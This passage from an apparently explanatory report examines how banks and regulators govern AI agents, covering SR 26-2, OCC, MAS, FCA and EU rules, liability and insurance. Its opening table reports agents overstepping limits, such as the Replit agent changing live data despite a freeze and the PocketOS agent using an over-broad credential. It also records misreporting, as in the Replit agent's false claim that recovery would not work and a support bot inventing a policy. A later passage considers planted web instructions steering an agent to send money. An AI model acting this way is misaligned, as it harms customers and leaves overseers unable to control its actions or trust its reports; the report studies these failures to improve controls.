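| Case | Boundary | Testing | Limits | Approval | Monitoring | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot | Unknown | Unknown | Could only give information | Unknown | A customer found the error | Payment after a tribunal ruling |
| Cursor support system | Unknown | Unknown | Could email an invented policy | Unknown | Customers found the error | Apology, one known refund |
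| Replit agent | A freeze, in writing only | Unknown | Could change live data | Required in writing, not enforced | Unknown | Worked, although the agent said it would not |
| PocketOS's Cursor agent | Rules against destructive actions, in writing only | Unknown | Credential opened the whole account | None on the route it used | Founder noticed within minutes | Worked, after more than 30 hours |
| Knight Capital | $2 million for the account, not enforced | No retest of old code | No firm-wide block on orders | No second check of the installation | 97 emails ignored, no automatic alarm | Staff made the fault worse |
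| Hugging Face breach | No internet access | The failure occurred in a test | Isolation failed | Unknown | Warning signs missed | Credentials cancelled, full cost unknown |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Missile criteria too broad | Unknown | Unknown | Given in about a minute | Identification failed | Impossible |
| Navy drone boats | Unknown | The failures occurred in tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Captain rescued, contract paused |

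"Unknown" appears most often under testing. Companies usually explain what went wrong and what they fixed, but not which tests they had run beforehand. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Replit never tested whether its agent would obey a freeze, or tested it and got a reassuring result. The second possibility would be more worrying for another company deciding how much to rely on its own tests.

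The amount of harm depended heavily on whether anyone could undo the action. PocketOS and SaaStr recovered their data, although neither could rely on recovery at the time. Knight could stop its program but could not cancel 4 million completed trades.

### Why incident databases cannot give rates

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, including the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry on the Replit deletion. It is tempting to count such entries and conclude that agents are becoming more or less dangerous. But the number of entries depends on three things:

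k = N × f × q

Here *k* is the number of entries, *N* the number of tasks that agents carry out, *f* the share that end in a harmful failure, and *q* the share of those failures that reach the database. People want to know *f*, but only *k* is public. If entries rose from 10 to 40 a year while *q* stayed the same, the failure rate would have halved with an eightfold growth in use, but doubled if use had only doubled.

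Even a good estimate of *N* may leave the failure rate unclear. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in roughly one sortie in 20,000, killing three people in total. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the failure rate per observation far lower.

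Reporting is also selective. Lemkin runs a large online community, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Blaze Media (2026) mentions another agent that deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. An accountant who lost her inbox in the same way might have told only her colleagues. Air Canada's error became public because a customer took a claim for a few hundred dollars to a tribunal, while others who received the same answer may have given up. Many minor failures probably go unreported, as do many serious ones that companies settled privately.

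The entries vary in reliability. The AI Incident Database's *Anysphere AI Support Bot for Cursor Reportedly Invents Login Policy* entry uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" because it summarises news stories without independent investigation. The PocketOS entry includes Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the deletion to Friday 25 April. That date was a Saturday, and by Crane's account the deletion took place on the afternoon of Friday 24 April. Official records can also contain mistakes. The fares and taxes listed in the Moffatt decision give a difference of C$670.88, which is C$20 more than the tribunal awarded.

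Ng and colleagues surveyed 52 public incidents from 2016 to early 2026 and judged that better controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them (77 per cent) and reduced the harm in another 11. They present this as a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident. The sample contains only failures that became public, so the same percentage may not apply to all failures in service. It is also easier to name the right control after an incident, and the researchers were arguing for this kind of control.

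Some details in their summaries have changed in the retelling. They write that Cursor had to refund "users", whereas its cofounder mentioned refunding one developer. They also write that the Replit agent created 4,000 fake users to hide the deletion, but neither SaaStr's account nor Fortune's mentions this. Such errors do little to weaken the evidence that a type of failure can happen, but they make totals of losses or victims unreliable.

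Incident reports are most useful as a source of test cases. For example, in a test copy of its systems, the bank with the fee-refund agent could leave a credential with too many permissions in a file the agent can read, then give the agent a task that its own credential doesn't permit. The test would show how this agent behaves in that situation, but not how often the situation arises.

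## Supervision, liability and independent checks in commerce

A bank that runs the fee-refund agent answers to its supervisors, who can object to weak controls, and to its customers, who can demand their money back. It can also pay outsiders to check the agent. US supervisors already had a method, called model risk management, for software that banks rely on, but in April 2026 they decided not to extend it to agents.

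### How banks manage model risk

A bank may use a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and it can lose money if the estimate is wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) separates a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and assumptions, from its materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model and for what purpose. Even an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misapplies it, for example by using a mortgage model to approve car loans.

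A bank normally validates a model before relying on it. Validators examine the design and assumptions, compare predictions with what actually happened, and check that the model still works as conditions change. Suppose a model predicts that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 260 default instead of the expected 200. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 14, so a gap of 60 would suggest a faulty model. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so validators also have to check whether a bad year explains the gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, recalls that banks' models underestimated how closely losses would move together before the 2008 financial crisis.

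The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. It applies to bought models too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the April guidance, SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

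Most of the fee-refund agent would fall outside the guidance even without the footnote. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A program that estimates the chance that a refund request is fraudulent would count as a model, but the $50 cap would not because it is a fixed rule. The language model that reads the customer's message fits the definition poorly because it produces text and tool requests.

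The exclusion changes less than it seems to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The footnote doesn't stop them from acting on the same grounds over a bank's agent.

### Flexibility or uncertainty

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade body, had told the White House that supervisors interpreted the old guidance inconsistently and that the resulting uncertainty was a barrier to adopting AI. Rules designed for statistical models could also create pointless work if examiners applied them rigidly to language models. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion article, says the agencies made the exclusion because the technology changes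 too fast for a fixed framework, not because agents need no governance.

But the trade body thought the principles should apply to AI and had asked the agencies to clarify how. The agencies responded by removing generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The first American Banker article supports dropping a framework that doesn't fit but objects to dropping it without a replacement, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents. The article overstates the importance of a Government Accountability Office finding that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines rules broadly, so the finding meant that Congress could review the guidance, but it did not make the guidance binding on banks.

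Hsu and colleagues add that the exclusion has made it harder for banks and regulators to discuss agents in the same terms. Hsu used to head the OCC, so he knows how examiners work, but he is also proposing his own vocabulary.

Events since April have mostly supported the critics. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to seek public comments on banks' use of agentic AI "in the near future", but no such request appears to have followed by early December. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that examiners were already asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves an agent's actions, whether they can audit its decisions and how they would shut it down. In October, banks therefore needed answers to questions that no US banking agency had yet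 set out in a public framework for AI.

### What OCC examiners may ask

The OCC issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing, vendors and recovery from failures. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, the term federal agencies now use, and discloses that AI helped prepare the document.

The OCC suggests that a bank write down an agent's limits in testable terms, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Examiners may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For instance, if the fee-refund agent correctly answered a mortgage question, the customer would be satisfied, but the bank would still have to find out why the agent had answered it.

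The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers, which reflect factors such as the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed and how independently the agent acts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the second, "high". Greenberg Traurig points out that the OCC does not assign fixed controls to each tier.

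Two banks could read the framework and reach different conclusions about how much testing is enough. The OCC uses words such as "may" and "could" throughout and tells banks that it does not expect them to assess themselves against it. That gives flexibility to a small bank with a simple agent, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about unclear expectations. The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. Mayer Brown described it in November as the first of its kind from a federal bank regulator.

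Before the framework came out, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some suitable tools. They also need the power to use them. The agencies recently raised the threshold for criticising banks, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants them to reverse this because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her letter concerned cyber threats, but the higher threshold could affect the supervision of agents generally. An examiner who finds an overly broad credential before it has caused a loss may struggle to show that the problem is serious enough to criticise.

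FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC is reconsidering its examinations of banks' technology and has asked how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. A staged release with low caps would be a good example of a controlled experiment.

### Duties and advice elsewhere

Singapore took the opposite approach to SR 26-2. On 7 October 2026, MAS, the country's financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) lists four expectations: oversight by the board, controls throughout an AI system's life, management of risks from suppliers, and effort in proportion to the risk. Institutions should have their governance, inventories and risk assessments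 ready by October 2027, and their testing, monitoring and other controls a year later.

The guidelines are less burdensome than their scope suggests. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), an institution that uses AI only for work such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings can rely on a basic policy, such as one that bars staff from entering client information. AI that makes credit decisions needs much stricter controls. An institution remains accountable for AI that a supplier built. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

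MAS guidelines are not law, although Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes these expectations as "requirements" that will enter into force. An institution commits no offence by departing from the guidelines, but MAS can consider how well it follows them when assessing its risk. They therefore carry more weight than SR 26-2 but less than a binding rule. SAFR, the checkpoint for agents that MAS developed with industry, is weaker still because firms can ignore it.

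The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, above all the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing foreseeable harm. As de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues observe, rules of this kind apply to what happens to customers, not just to a firm's documents. If the fee-refund agent refused refunds more often to people who wrote poor English, a UK bank could be in breach even if the agent had passed all its tests. The Duty is legally binding but has no provisions specific to agents, so a firm has to work out which tests and limits would satisfy the FCA.

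FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, also applies its existing rules whatever technology a broker uses. Its supervision rule requires a broker to maintain a system reasonably designed to keep its business within the law, and a broker can't escape that duty by handing work to an AI agent. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take steps that are hard to trace afterwards. These warnings are only advice, but the supervision rule is binding, as is the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule. That rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires brokers to have limits that take effect before an order reaches the market.

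The EU's AI Act creates new duties for only a few financial uses of AI. Its high-risk category covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks and design for human oversight, and the banks and insurers using them will have to assign competent people to that oversight. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

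The fee-refund agent would not normally be high-risk under the Act, even though it pays out money by itself. Nor would an agent like the one at DBS that drafts assessments of corporate borrowers, because the high-risk category for credit assessment covers people, not companies. The OCC's tiers depend on consequences and autonomy, so an American examiner could classify an agent that makes large corporate payments as "critical" even if it falls outside the EU's high-risk list.

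| Text | Duty or advice? | Effect on the fee-refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Advice | None, because it leaves out agents |
| OCC framework | Advice to examiners | Examiners may ask about its purpose, limits and shutdown |
| MAS guidelines | Expectations, with some weight in supervision | A bank in Singapore should list it and assess its risk by October 2027 |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Duty | A UK bank must prevent foreseeable harm to retail customers |
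| FINRA supervision rule | Duty | None for a bank, but a broker must supervise a similar agent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Duty from December 2027 | Probably none, since it does not assess credit |

### When a company's own agent is wrong

In the Air Canada case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

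A small-claims decision from British Columbia doesn't bind other courts, even in that province, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. A bank chooses its agent, sets the agent's limits and benefits from the work, while customers can do none of this. A bank that could blame the software would also have less reason to test it.

US regulators start from a similar position. According to Legal 500, the OCC holds that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, and it warns about agents that invent fees, rates or policies. A false statement about a fee could break the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The OCC suggests that, after such an error, the bank find everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently check that it has put things right. For example, if the fee-refund agent wrongly told 500 customers that a fee was not refundable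 and only 20 complained, the bank would need its logs to find the other 480.

Customers have clearer protection when money leaves an account by mistake. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, a customer can report an incorrect electronic transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the customer in the meantime, and must correct an error within one business day of confirming it. The same rules apply whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake.

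The bank may then try to recover its loss from the vendor, but vendors' contracts often cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker. Under such a cap, a bank that pays a vendor $100,000 a year would bear at least $1.9 million of a $2 million loss. Mayer Brown recommends writing the agent's authority into the contract, including when it must stop and ask a person. A vendor might accept liability only for serious breaches, but the bank can still require it to report minor ones. Those reports could reveal a weak control before it causes a large loss.

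### When a customer's own agent is wrong

Blaze Media reports that Wells Fargo's and Citi's terms make customers responsible for the mistakes of any agent they let into their accounts, so the banks "can't be held accountable" for losses. This overstates the banks' legal protection, because customers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

But the Act may not help them much. It limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but Regulation E generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. If that person exceeds the customer's instructions, the customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule was written for people such as relatives who borrow a bank card, and its application to AI agents is partly untested.

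| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the customer's password and moves $1,000 | The bank bears most of it. The customer's share is at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and usually at most $500 after that |
| The customer gives her agent the password, and it pays a bill of $100 as $1,000 | The customer, unless the payee returns the money or the agent's developer compensates her |
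| She tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but it makes another transfer | The bank, for transfers after the notice |
| A fake agent tricks her into revealing the password, and a criminal uses it | The bank bears most of it, because the criminal got access by fraud |
| A criminal plants instructions on a web page, and her genuine agent sends him $1,000 | Unclear |

The last case is the hardest. The customer willingly gave the agent access, which favours the bank. But a criminal caused the transfer and she gained nothing from it, so she could argue that nobody with actual authority made the transfer. Regulation E also defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or treat the agent as the customer's own tool.

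These rules cover consumers' electronic transfers but not business accounts or most securities trades. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to rely on her contracts with the broker and the agent's developer.

The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, which is difficult when an agent logs in with the customer's password and looks just like her. A separate connection for the agent would help both sides by recording what the customer had allowed. According to Blaze Media, the technology investor David Sacks cites American Express's connection with Meta's Muse, which he says lets users easily grant, limit and revoke access. If a customer had limited her agent to $200 a month, the record would show whether the agent or the bank had failed to respect the limit.

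### Certificates and independent tests

A company that applies for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover. Auditors then check whether it has policies on AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, and finds and corrects its own failures. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter audits each year.

An auditor at the bank might confirm that staff are supposed to review every agent's credentials, then examine a sample of those reviews. If the sample didn't include the fee-refund agent, the bank could receive a certificate even though that agent's credential opened every customer's account. An independent tester would instead ask the agent for a $60 refund and try to use its credential on a stranger's account. Her results would apply only to that agent in that configuration, as with the highest level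 of the Agent Reliability Profile.

The two checks work best together. An independent test can go out of date the day after it ends if the vendor replaces the model. A sound management system makes it more likely that someone will notice the change and order another test.

Few vendors publish results from outside testers. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found no information about third-party testing for 23 of its 30 products. The index covers prominent products with substantial autonomy: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. It records 45 kinds of information about each, and developers had a chance to correct the entries. Because the sample favours well-known products, it can't give a rate for the whole market. For the seven products with some outside testing, the tester may have examined only the underlying model or one security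 feature rather than a complete deployment.

Some companies now certify individual agents. A buyer could learn more from such a certificate than from one for a management system, provided the certifier publishes the tests, the configuration, the failures and the expiry date. There does not yet appear to be a public study showing that certified agents cause less harm in service than similar uncertified ones.

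Such a study is feasible. Suppose uncertified agents make one wrong payment in 1,000 and certified agents make half as many. Researchers would need about 47,000 payments from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each agent paid 3,000 refunds a month, 16 agents in each group would provide enough data in a month. The groups would need to do similar work. Even then, a lower error rate would not prove that the certificate caused it, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

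### Insurance

Insurers have a financial reason to judge agents accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate the risk. American Banker reports that since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. This suggests that some insurers want to avoid the risk or price it separately, though it doesn't show how many have used the wording.

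The exclusion probably matters less for the fee-refund agent than it seems, because general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A bank would usually rely on its professional liability, crime or cyber insurance for mistaken payments or leaked data, and it should check whether those policies also exclude AI.

According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in the same article, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. But that growth is measured from a year before most people had used the technology, and the figure doesn't show how many of the lawsuits involved agents or how many succeeded. An insurer would need the number of claims, the cost of each and the number of agents in service.

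Without such data, enforced limits can make an agent easier to insure. A $5,000 daily cap on refunds limits the bank's losses from wrong refunds to about $1.8 million a year, whatever the model does. An insurer can verify the cap and set a price with that maximum in mind. The harm from disclosing customers' data has no similar ceiling, so that risk is likely to be harder to price.
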